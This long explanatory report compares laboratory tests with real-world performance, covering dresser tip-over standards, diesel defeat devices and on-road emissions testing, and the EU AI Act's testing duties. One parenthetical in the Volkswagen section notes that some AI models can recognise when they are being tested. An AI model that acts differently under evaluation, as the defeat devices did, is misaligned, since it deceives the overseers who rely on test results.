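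Carpet usually makes a dresser easier to tip. Staff found the weight that would tip each of 13 dressers, with many combinations of open and full drawers, on a hard floor and then on carpet. In 94% of 1,221 comparisons, the dresser took less weight to tip on carpet, and the average difference was 7.6 pounds. The front feet sink into carpet, so the dresser leans forward slightly. Staff could imitate this by tilting the dresser about 1.5 degrees, and furniture makers pointed out that a 0.43-inch block under the back would do this more simply. A condition from real homes thus became an easy, repeatable part of a static test.

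### How hard a climbing child pulls

Measuring the effect of a climbing child took more work. In the University of Michigan study, researchers used two horizontal bars to represent drawer fronts and adjusted them to each child's reach. Sensors recorded the forces as the children, aged 20 to 65 months, climbed onto the bars, leaned back, bounced, yanked and hung. The researchers also filmed the children from the side to estimate where each child's centre of mass was.

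To turn these forces into a test, CPSC used moments. A moment is a force multiplied by its distance from a pivot, and the pivot here is the line through the dresser's front feet. The dresser tips when the moment pulling it forward exceeds the moment with which its own weight holds it back. For a child stepping up onto the furniture, CPSC estimated the forward moment in pound-feet as:

*M* = (1.08*x* + 0.52) × *W*

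*W* is the child's weight in pounds, and *x* is the distance in feet that the drawer extends beyond the dresser's front feet. The 1.08 accounts for a climbing child pushing down with slightly more than its own weight. The 0.52 is there mainly because the child's centre of mass is about six inches in front of the drawer. To stay in that position, the child pulls with its hands and pushes with its feet, and these forces also tip the dresser forward.

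For a drawer that extends one foot, the expression in brackets equals 1.60, so a climbing child has 1.6 times the effect of an equal still weight on the drawer's edge. For a drawer that extends only six inches, the child produces a moment of 1.06 × *W* and the still weight produces 0.5 × *W*, so climbing more than doubles the effect.

A hypothetical dresser weighs 130 lb and stands on a block that imitates carpet. Its drawers are all empty and open 1 ft, and its centre of gravity is 0.6 ft behind the front feet, so its weight resists forward tipping with a moment of 130 × 0.6 = 78 lb-ft.

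- A still 60-pound weight on the edge of a drawer produces 60 pound-feet, so the dresser stays up.
- A 60-pound child climbing the drawers produces 1.6 × 60 = 96 pound-feet, so the dresser tips over.

The heaviest child who could climb it safely would weigh just under 49 pounds.

If the open drawers hold 60 pounds of clothes, with their center of mass 0.4 feet in front of the dresser's front feet, the clothes pull forward with 24 pound-feet and leave only 54 to hold the dresser up. Even the stationary 60-pound weight would then tip it, and so would a climbing child of about 34 pounds. The average weight CPSC found in reports of tip-over incidents was 34.7 pounds.

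CPSC's 2022 rule combined these conditions in one test. The tester tilted the dresser to imitate carpet, opened every drawer that a locking mechanism did not hold shut, and, if at least half of the storage space was open, filled the drawers with simulated clothing. The tester then measured the moment needed to tip the dresser. For drawers extending one foot, that moment had to exceed about 82 pound-feet, the value the formula gives for a climbing child of just over 51 pounds.

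The rule did not protect against everything a child might do. Leaning back, bouncing and yanking all produced larger moments than stepping up, but CPSC based its threshold on stepping up because climbing was common in the accident reports and the more extreme behaviour was not directly observed in them. The test itself is static. The tester can add weights to the drawer until the dresser tips, then compare the result with the threshold, which came from measurements of children in motion.

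### The STURDY Act and the 3-1 vote

The Commission approved its rule in October 2022 by three votes to one, and the rule was due to take effect in May 2023. In December, the STURDY Act instead gave priority to a suitable voluntary standard if one appeared within 60 days. ASTM met that deadline by publishing F2057-23 on 6 February 2023.

Of its three stability tests, the first uses open drawers with simulated clothing on a flat floor, the second is the steady 10-pound "dynamic force" pull, and the third puts 60 pounds on a drawer with the dresser tilted and everything open. The main difference from CPSC's rule is that the clothes and the child's weight are in separate tests:

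| | 2019 standard | CPSC's 2022 rule | F2057-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other drawers while the child's weight is on one | Closed | Open | Open |
| Clothes and child's weight in the same test | No | Yes, if at least half of the storage space is open | No |
| Carpet | No | Yes | Only in the weight test |
| Moment to withstand, for a drawer extending one foot | 50 pound-feet | About 82 pound-feet | 60 pound-feet |
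| Outward pull | None | 17.2 pounds | 10 pounds |

The invented dresser would fail CPSC's rule by a wide margin, but it would pass all three tests in F2057-23, assuming it is four feet tall. It stays up with its drawers full when nobody touches it, a 10-pound pull at the top produces only 40 pound-feet of torque, and it holds 60 pounds when empty.

The outward pull in the 2022 rule is the average that children aged two to five achieved in a strength study. The "dynamic force" test therefore applies less force than the average child in that study did.

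In April 2023 the Commission decided, again by three votes to one, that F2057-23 met the Act's requirements. In *Statement on Mandatory Safety Standards for Clothing Storage Units*, Boyle (2023) explains why she voted with the majority after supporting the stricter rule six months earlier. She wrote that Congress had changed the Commission's instructions and that the new law did not align with the rule. The Commission now had to decide whether the voluntary standard met Congress's criteria. She thought it reasonable to conclude that it did, although "people of good will could decide otherwise". The new standard also included carpet and open drawers in a way that earlier editions had not, so it would give children protection they had lacked.

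Groups with no obvious reason to favour the industry supported the majority. CPSC lists letters in favour of the standard from Parents Against Tip-Overs, Consumer Reports and the child-safety group Kids in Danger. The parents' group wrote one of its letters jointly with a furniture trade association. The wording of the Act also supports the majority. It allows "a series of tests", which suggests that the conditions need not all appear in the same test, and it requires tests that simulate the weight of a 60-pound child, which a 60-pound weight does.

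Commissioner Richard Trumka disagreed, and in the title of his published statement he called the decision a "grave error" that increased children's risk of death. CPSC's earlier work provides a strong argument for his view. In its 2022 rule, the agency said that its test combined open drawers, clothes, carpet and climbing because they often occur together. By the agency's formula, a 60-pound weight on a drawer extended by one foot represents a climbing child of only 37.5 pounds. Most of the children in the accident reports weighed less than that, but some children who died while climbing weighed up to 45 pounds. The Commission could also have found the voluntary standard inadequate, in which case the Act would have required it to write its own rule by the end of 2023.

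The two sides were partly answering different questions. The majority's reading of the Act is defensible, except perhaps on "dynamic force". As a safety measure, F2057-23 is much better than the 2019 standard but clearly weaker than the rule it replaced. It also excludes units that weigh less than 30 pounds when empty. CPSC had found no deaths or serious injuries that it could firmly link to such units, but it weighed a 16-pound plastic one that would reach almost 70 pounds when full of clothes. The Commission can't add to the standard on its own initiative until after December 2027.

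### Why the rules took so long

These two cases were chosen because the delays were long, so they can't show how common such delays are. They can show why rules are delayed, and four reasons have at least some support.

The lack of an agreed method is the best explanation for the delay with ships. The IMO sub-committee turned down the Polish proposals because it didn't think it could write a usable rule, and its later difficulties suggest that this concern was real. Even with modern computers, the work took 12 years instead of three or four. The explanation is much weaker for dressers. Calculating moments takes only school physics, and the missing number came from a single study of 40 children, so somebody could probably have done the work soon after the first edition of the standard in 2000.

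**People disputed what caused the accidents.** If most accidents at sea are due to human error, the remedy is better training. If children die because nobody was watching them or because their parents had not anchored the dresser to the wall, the remedy is to educate parents. Both standards partly reflected this view, since they dealt with the hazard their tests omitted by warning the captain or the parent. CPSC also tried education, starting a campaign called Anchor It! in 2015. But in a 2018 survey by Consumer Reports, only 10% of people with a dresser had anchored it. Researchers studying supervision found that children aged two to five are out of a supervising parent's sight for about 20% of their waking time. None of the fatal accidents happened under direct adult supervision, which supports making dressers that stay upright when no adult is watching at least as strongly as it supports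 more supervision.

**Designs changed after the data were collected.** The ships used to derive the 1968 criteria had little in common with a 260-metre container ship. Old data can also make a rule too strict. Kobyliński notes that large cruise ships often have trouble meeting the weather criterion because of their high sides, although experience suggests that they are reasonably safe. In the furniture case, the televisions placed on dressers changed more than the dressers did. Nearly all the televisions in tip-over accidents were heavy box-shaped sets, which are now rare, so the accident record partly reflects a danger that is disappearing. If a committee had waited for the old sets to disappear, injuries would have fallen without any change to the dressers, but tip-overs without a television still killed at least five children in 2021.

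**Some firms benefited from the existing test.** A hull that resists parametric rolling may burn more fuel, and shipowners pay for fuel every day but may never meet the waves that cause such rolling. Only 98 of the 188 dressers that CPSC tested could hold 60 pounds even with the other drawers closed, so a stricter test meant redesigning a large part of the market. One maker of light plastic units said that CPSC's rule would ban a kind of product that had sold about 15 million units in 25 years. This shows that firms had a motive to resist changes, but not that they blocked any, and the available accounts of the committees don't record who opposed which change.

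ASTM revised its dresser standard seven times between 2000 and 2019 without adding carpet or clothes to the stability tests. It then published an edition that included both, about ten weeks after CPSC issued a stricter rule and less than six weeks after Congress offered a way to replace that rule. The committee had already been discussing and voting on changes for years. But a lack of technical knowledge can hardly have been the main obstacle by then, and the threat of a stricter rule probably helped the members agree.

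## Measurements of the same vehicles in the laboratory and on the road

Engineers can measure how many grams of a pollutant a car emits per kilometre in the official laboratory test, then attach instruments to the same car and measure the same thing in traffic. Nobody can make the same comparison for a dresser, because that would mean measuring its stability while a family uses it for ten years. The two pollutants that matter here are nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage lungs and help to form ozone, and carbon dioxide (CO2), which rises with the amount of fuel burned.

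### The laboratory cycle

In the official test, a driver runs a car on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds shown on a screen. The rollers imitate the resistance of air and road, and analysers measure the exhaust. The American cycle for cars, FTP-75, covers about 11 miles at an average of 21 mph and never goes above 57 mph. Europe's old cycle, the NEDC, took just under 20 minutes and repeated one gentle pattern of town driving four times before a short, faster section.

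Besides following a known schedule, a car in the laboratory differs from a car on the road in ways its own sensors can detect. For example, nobody turns the steering wheel, and the air temperature stays within a narrow range.

### Truck engines in the 1990s

American makers of heavy truck engines had to meet a NOx limit in a test with the engine on a laboratory stand. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) that the test covered more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque (turning force) and averaged the results. A truck on a long highway journey instead runs at nearly the same speed for hours. According to DieselNet, an information service on diesel engines, the engines' electronic controls switched during highway driving to settings that saved fuel but produced more NOx.

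The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says that seven companies sold 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted up to three times the NOx that the standard allowed. EPA considered the software a "defeat device", which American law prohibits. In 1998 the companies agreed to a settlement that the Department of Justice valued at more than $1 billion, including an $83.4 million civil penalty. Most of the money was for redesigning and refitting engines.

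The makers never admitted breaking the law. Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reported their complaint that the agency had known about the test. They settled, so no court decided whether they were right. Their case was at least arguable, because a setting that saves fuel after long steady driving responds to a condition that the laboratory test lacks, which isn't quite the same as detecting the laboratory. Carol Browner, EPA's head at the time, rejected this distinction and said the makers had programmed the engines to distinguish a test from road driving.

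EPA learned from the case. Its *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) required makers of heavy diesel engines to measure exhaust with portable instruments on trucks in use, starting with the 2007 model year. But the programme did not include passenger cars, and Volkswagen's first American cars with test-detecting software were from the 2009 model year.

### Three diesel cars in California

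The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team checked each car for faults, fitted it with portable instruments and drove it over five routes in California, including a highway, three city centres and a mountain road. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, also ran two of the cars through the official cycle in its laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that these two were Volkswagens.

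The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre:

| | First Volkswagen | Second Volkswagen | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it removes NOx | A trap that stores it | Injected urea | Injected urea |
| NOx in the laboratory | 0.022 g/km | 0.016 g/km | No laboratory run |
| NOx on the road | 15 to 35 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

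Both Volkswagens easily passed the laboratory tests. On the road, the first emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre as in the laboratory, and the second roughly 14 to 54 times as much. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, because cold engines usually emit more.

The laboratory results were also very repeatable, varying by only about 0.002 to 0.006 grams per kilometre between runs. The first car's emissions were at least 0.6 grams per kilometre higher on the road, and more laboratory runs would not have revealed this difference.

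Thompson and colleagues rightly limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested. But three cars were enough to cause concern, because a manufacturer installs the same control software in every car of a given model.

It still took regulators more than a year to establish the cause. EPA's notice of violation, dated 18 September 2015, says that Volkswagen blamed technical issues and unexpected driving conditions, and admitted to the software only when the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation. The software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to recognise the official test. It then turned the emission controls fully on, and reduced their effect in normal driving. (Some AI models can also recognise that they are probably being tested.)

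According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, some of which emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. A week after its first notice, EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices as part of its regular checks. Volkswagen agreed to a multi-billion-dollar settlement in 2016. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims.

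### Passing the test and achieving its purpose

Coglianese and Jennifer Nash studied the truck case in detail after the Volkswagen scandal. In *The Law of the Test* (2017), they argue that a performance rule requires "the passing of a test" and leaves the means to the firm. The public wants clean air, but a regulator can't certify an engine against that aim, so it chooses a limit and a test and certifies the engines that pass. Cleaning the exhaust usually makes an engine more expensive, less efficient or less powerful, which customers notice, whereas they can't see NOx. Engineers can therefore use their freedom over the means to find the cheapest way to pass the test instead of the cheapest way to clean the exhaust.

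Designing a product to pass a test can cause harm even if nobody cheats. Coglianese gives the example of American airbags, which makers designed to pass a crash test with a dummy the size of an average man. The airbags protected many people, but they opened with a force suited to that dummy and killed some children and small adults in otherwise minor crashes. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes.

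The law required makers not only to pass the test but also to avoid defeat devices, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty. But EPA checked every model against the test, while for years it had no routine check that would have revealed Volkswagen's software. A firm that thinks only about the risk of getting caught will treat these two obligations very differently.

The problem may not be peculiar to performance rules. If EPA had instead required every diesel car to have a NOx trap or a urea system, the two Volkswagens would have passed inspection, because they had this equipment. American cars have also become far cleaner since the 1970s under the same kind of rule that failed here, so two scandals don't show that performance rules usually fail. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash advise regulators to expect firms to look for ways around a test and to keep searching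 for signs that they are doing so. Driving a few cars on the road with portable instruments is a cheap way to do that.

### Three causes of a gap

A car can emit more on the road than in the laboratory for at least three reasons, and only one of them involves deception.

**The laboratory cycle omits some driving conditions.** It has no hills, headwinds, roof boxes or cold mornings. The third car in California is a likely example of the effect, since it met the limit on the highway and in cities but emitted about ten times as much on a mountain road.

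**Makers tune the car to the cycle, sometimes lawfully.** Under the old European procedure, a maker could start the test with a fully charged battery, which saved the engine some work, and could choose the warm end of the permitted temperature range. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, a report for the ICCT, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) estimate that real CO2 emissions exceeded official ones by 4% for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37% for those registered in 2016. The cycle stayed the same for those 15 years, so the conditions it omitted can't explain most of the growth unless people's driving or equipment changed a great deal. In 2009 the EU adopted CO2 targets for carmakers based on the laboratory values, and the growing gap is what one would expect from Goodhart's law.

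A car's software can detect the test, as it did in the Volkswagens, but a road measurement alone could not prove this. An investigator can look for evidence of it by changing something that shouldn't matter much, such as the order of the cycle's phases. If emissions jump, the car is probably responding to the test itself. Germany's motor transport authority ran such tests on 53 diesel models after the scandal.

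Many European diesels cleaned their exhaust fully only within a range of outside temperatures, and makers said that this protected the engine. In July 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Volkswagen software that allowed full cleaning only between 15 and 33 °C was a defeat device. It also held that a maker could not justify a defeat device that would operate for most of the year under normal European conditions. Laboratory tests were always run between 20 and 30 °C, so the cars cleaned their exhaust fully during them without the software having to recognise a laboratory.

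### Europe's on-road test

From September 2017, new car models in the EU had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test in addition to the laboratory cycle. A technician attaches a portable analyser to the exhaust pipe, and somebody drives the car on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes. Because traffic varies, the maker can't know the exact sequence of speeds in advance.

The rules limit which trips count. About a third of the distance must be in town, a third on country roads and a third on motorways, with at least 16 kilometres of each. As first written, the rules covered temperatures from −7 to 35 °C and altitudes up to 1,300 metres, with higher emissions allowed near these extremes. They also excluded very aggressive or very timid driving and routes with too much climbing. A mountain drive like the one in California might therefore not count. These limits make results from different trips easier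 to compare, but designers could also tune cars to keep emissions low only within them.

The law then multiplies the laboratory limit by a conformity factor. A car passes if

measured NOx ≤ conformity factor × laboratory limit

For diesel cars the laboratory limit is 80 milligrams per kilometre. Suppose a car emits 100 mg/km on a valid trip:

| Conformity factor | In force for new models from | NOx allowed on the road | Result at 100 mg/km |
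|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2017 | 168 mg/km | Pass |
| 1.43 | 2020 | 114 mg/km | Pass |
| 1.1 | 2023 | 88 mg/km | Fail |

The European Commission gave two reasons for the factor: portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, and makers needed time to redesign their cars. The second reason explains most of the original 2.1. The first is fair, but instrument error can go either way. A car that really emits 100 mg/km might measure 90 or 110, and a margin that only raises the limit always favours the maker. That may be the right choice if wrongly refusing a car is very expensive, but it worsens air quality. As instruments improved, the Commission reduced the margin for error from 50% in its original plan to 10%.

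Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were trying to reduce air pollution, took the Commission to court over the factors it had set in 2016. They objected that the factors let a car meet the European standard while emitting more than the limit that the European Parliament and the member states had agreed. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the factors in effect changed the limit, which the Commission had no power to do alone. The court left the factors in force for a time so that carmakers would not be left without rules to follow.

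Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to bring the case. It did not decide whether the Commission had been allowed to set the factors.

The on-road test seems to have greatly reduced emissions from diesel cars, even with a generous conformity factor. In 2014 the ICCT compiled road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars from Europe and the United States and found that they averaged about seven times the European limit, or about 560 mg/km. A car with those emissions would fail the on-road limit of 168 mg/km. Later test programmes found that diesel cars approved under the new rules mostly stayed below 80 mg/km on valid trips. The test may not account for all of this improvement, because prosecutions and city bans on older diesels also pushed makers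 to reduce emissions. However, makers introduced much better exhaust treatment just as the test became compulsory. Emissions can still be considerably higher on trips outside the test's permitted conditions.

### Fuel meters in millions of cars

A test with portable instruments covers a few cars for a few hours, but for CO2 the EU now has measurements from cars driven by ordinary owners. According to the European Environment Agency, new cars have had to carry a meter since 2021 that records the distance driven and the fuel or electricity used. The Commission compares these records with the official values from the WLTP, the longer and faster laboratory cycle that replaced the NEDC. The latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans registered between 2021 and 2024.

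Díaz and colleagues analysed about 8 million cars from the previous release. Cars with combustion engines, including hybrids that cannot be plugged in, emitted 18% more CO2 than their official values if registered in 2021 and 19% if registered in 2023. The sample isn't random, because garages and inspectors mostly read the meters when a car comes in, and the owner must consent. On a German website where drivers log their own fuel use, the gap was only 11 to 12%. Both sources show the gap growing slightly, but it is still much smaller in both than the 37% under the old cycle, so changing the laboratory test evidently helped.

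The gap between official and real CO2 emissions is much larger for plug-in hybrids. Those registered in 2021 emitted 3.7 times the official value, and those registered in 2023 emitted 5 times. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* (2026), by the clean-transport campaign group T&E, makes the same comparison for cars registered in 2024. It reports that plug-in hybrids emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official value of 24. Conventional cars emitted 169 grams, so by this count a plug-in hybrid emitted only 14% less.

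Most of this gap comes from an assumption about owners. A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery or its engine, and the official value depends on a "utility factor", the share of distance that regulators expect people to drive electrically. In simplified form:

official CO2 = (1 − utility factor) × CO2 when running on the engine

According to T&E, the official figures for plug-in hybrids from 2021 to 2023 assumed 84% electric driving, while the cars' meters recorded 27%. A hypothetical car that emits 160 grams per kilometre on its engine would have an official value of 0.16 × 160, or about 26 grams. With the real share, the value would be 0.73 × 160, or about 117 grams, 4.6 times as much. T&E also found that these cars emit an average of 68 grams per kilometre in electric mode, because the motor is often too weak and the engine starts to help. This adds 0.27 × 68, or about 18 grams, and brings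 the total to 135, more than five times the official figure. The official figure could be this far off even if the laboratory measured the car perfectly, because the error comes from the assumption about how often people plug it in.

The gap also affects climate policy, since carmakers have to meet targets based on official values. Díaz and colleagues estimate that the official average for new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023 and the real average by only 15%. Excluding cars with no exhaust emissions, the real average fell by 1%.

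The error has been measured but not corrected. The Commission had planned to lower the utility factor on 29 November 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that on the day before, the Commission proposed to wait until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. The Commission said the delay would give carmakers time to invest and encourage longer electric ranges, and Germany's carmakers welcomed it. A longer range could well lead people to drive more on electricity, but by T&E's figures, official emissions fell by about 15% between cars registered in 2023 and those registered in 2024, while real emissions rose by 5%. Freezing the factor would continue to reward a longer range whether or not owners charge the car.

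### Why few other hazards allow this comparison

Exhaust is unusually easy to compare between the laboratory and the road because a car produces it whenever its engine runs. An hour of driving gives thousands of readings, and nobody has to get hurt. A handful of trips is enough to show that emissions on the road are 15 times the limit. Dresser tip-overs, by contrast, are too rare to measure by watching a few hundred homes, and researchers could not ethically watch a child pull a dresser over.

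Researchers can sometimes measure a physical quantity that leads to the accident, as the University of Michigan team did with the forces of climbing children. They must then calculate whether the force would cause the accident, and the calculation can be wrong. The same is true of exhaust, to a lesser extent. Instruments measure grams of NOx rather than illness. The truck engines may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths, but that figure, given by Coglianese and Nash, is an estimate.

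The same approach should work for a product's noise or electricity use, which are also measured in the same units in the laboratory and at home. For most injuries, regulators have to rely on accident reports. These rarely record how many people used the same product in the same way without harm, so regulators can't use them to calculate an injury rate to compare with the test results.

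## What AI laws and standards require to be tested

European law limits the NOx that a new diesel car may emit in the laboratory and specifies the test in detail, including the room temperature. The EU AI Act of 2024 also requires tests, but it contains no comparable limit or test method. Developers have to choose both themselves, at least until European standards define them more precisely.

Most testing requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

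### Tests before sale

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the provider (the firm that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must test a high-risk system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Setting these in advance is a safeguard, because a firm that sees the results first can usually find some measure on which its product did well. But the provider still chooses the metrics, the thresholds and the test inputs.

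Suppose a company sells a program that sorts job applications. The company requires the program to agree with experienced recruiters on at least 90% of applications, and tests it on 2,000 old ones. Of these, 90% are typed forms and 10% are scanned documents. The program agrees with the recruiters on 96% of the typed forms and 76% of the scans, so its overall score is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 76 = 94%, and it passes. For a customer who receives half of its applications as scans, the score will be 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 76 = 86%, which is below the threshold.

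Article 10 deals with part of this problem by requiring test data to be representative and to reflect the setting the provider intends for the system, so the company ought to find out how many scans its customers receive. However, old applications cannot show how people will react to the program. Applicants may start tailoring their applications to it, and recruiters may stop reading the ones it rejects. Only a dynamic test or a trial in use would reveal these reactions, and Article 9 permits both but does not require them.

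Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interacting with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later learning. The job program would have such a loop if it learned from past hires that it had itself recommended. Resilience to these errors and control of feedback loops are dynamic properties, but Article 15 doesn't specify how to test for them, and a provider could try to demonstrate them with fixed inputs and a written argument.

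### Who checks the results

Under Article 43, the provider alone carries out the conformity assessment for most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, education and credit. It checks its own quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process matches the documentation. The documentation has to include signed and dated test reports. American dresser makers also certify their own products, but they have to run a specific test that includes hanging 60 pounds on a drawer, whereas Article 43 sets no equivalent test.

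Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are subject to a stricter rule. Their providers can assess their own systems only if they apply harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, which reviews the quality system and the documentation. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, goes through the assessment those laws prescribe.

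A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, however, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This is sensible for small adjustments, since recertifying after each one would be impractical, but it means the first assessment has to cover versions of the system that don't exist yet.

### Trials with real users, and monitoring after sale

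Article 60 lets providers try a high-risk system in real-world conditions before selling it. In the 2024 text, the provider has to submit a plan to the national authority, get its approval and register the trial, which may last up to six months and be extended by six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This optional trial is the closest thing in the act to the on-road emissions test that Europe requires of carmakers.

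The safeguards also change what a trial measures. A recruiter who knows that somebody will review every recommendation may read the applications more carefully than usual. That is a reasonable trade-off for protecting applicants, but it means that even a successful trial leaves some uncertainty about ordinary use.

Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, much as makers of medical devices already do. Providers must systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before sale. A separate article requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days.

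By the definitions used for furniture and cars, the duties look like this:

| Provision | Kind of evidence | Compulsory before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, testing against metrics | Static or dynamic, as the provider chooses | Yes |
| Article 15, accuracy and robustness | Usually static, though some of the properties are dynamic | Yes |
| Article 43, conformity assessment | Review of documents and procedures, sometimes with tests by a notified body | Yes |
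| Article 60, real-world trial | Drawn from use under supervision | No |
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | Drawn from ordinary use | Only the plan |

A provider can therefore put a high-risk system on the market that no one has tested dynamically. The act doesn't forbid authorities from objecting that a static test was inadequate for a particular purpose, and for some systems they probably should. A static test would miss little about a program that labels X-rays one at a time, but a great deal about a tutoring program that talks to a child for an hour.

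### The harmonised standards at the end of 2026

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

By the end of 2026, the Commission had cited one harmonised standard. It is EN 18286:2026, on quality management, and it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard was adopted on 12 July, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

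Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to have written procedures for examining, testing and validating its systems before, during and after development, and to set how often staff carry them out. A provider whose quality system meets a harmonised standard for Article 17 is presumed to comply with that article, but not with Articles 9 and 15, so it still has to show by other means that its product is accurate.

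The standards closest to an actual product test were still drafts:

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent out for comment, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Comment period closed, January 2026 |
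| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent out for comment, May 2026 |

The titles and numbers come mainly from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. According to its later information sheet, the committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. Many of the published documents, such as one that sets competence requirements for AI ethicists, are not harmonised standards.

The draft on accuracy and robustness matters most for product testing. The Serbian standards body's entry for it, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, describes "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply across sectors and can be adapted to particular fields. This suggests that the final standard will cover how to choose and justify a metric but leave the provider to set the number. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is also horizontal, so it has to work for exam scoring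 as well as for lifts. The cybersecurity draft may be more definite. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, it will include objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves a given security objective. The entry also shows that the draft was due to go out for comment in August 2025 but went out in May 2026, with publication expected in January 2027.

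### Why the dates moved

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products with their own safety laws. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the law's recitals list late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start even if the accuracy standard is still a draft.

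There is a reasonable case for the 16-month delay, because without standards a small firm would have to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and hope that the authorities agreed. But the delay's effects can last much longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate rule. A firm that launches its job program in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design may never have to show that the program meets Articles 9 and 15. The rule also gives firms a reason to avoid significant improvements.

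The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", according to a legal update on Mondaq, so that AI that merely assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody. It moved AI in machinery out of the act's direct control as well, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The move could be an improvement, because somebody who knows how people get hurt by a particular kind of machine may well write a better test than a committee that has to cover every use of AI.

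### Who drafts the standards

To save time, the standards organisations changed their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if national members support a draft in the comment round, the organisations can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary, and everybody can still comment. However, a standard could go into use with a serious weakness in a test even after a member had pointed it out. In the furniture case, the next version was often several years away.

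The European Commission can still refuse to cite a poor standard. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the EU's Ombudsman, it said it would check whether each standard guarantees the level of protection that the law requires. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as non-voting observers, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But the Commission also said it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. If a static test and a dynamic test were both adequate, the committee would presumably choose between them.

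The inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the committee and that the public should know whom the experts work for. When it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the responsible department replied that it held no documents showing them. The Commission responded to the complaint by arguing that standardisation is a private, consensus-based activity and that the standards organisations must report to it every six months on who takes part.

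The Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), was not satisfied with the written reply, and in April she asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness. On 27 November she asked the Commission for more transparency in the drafting of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

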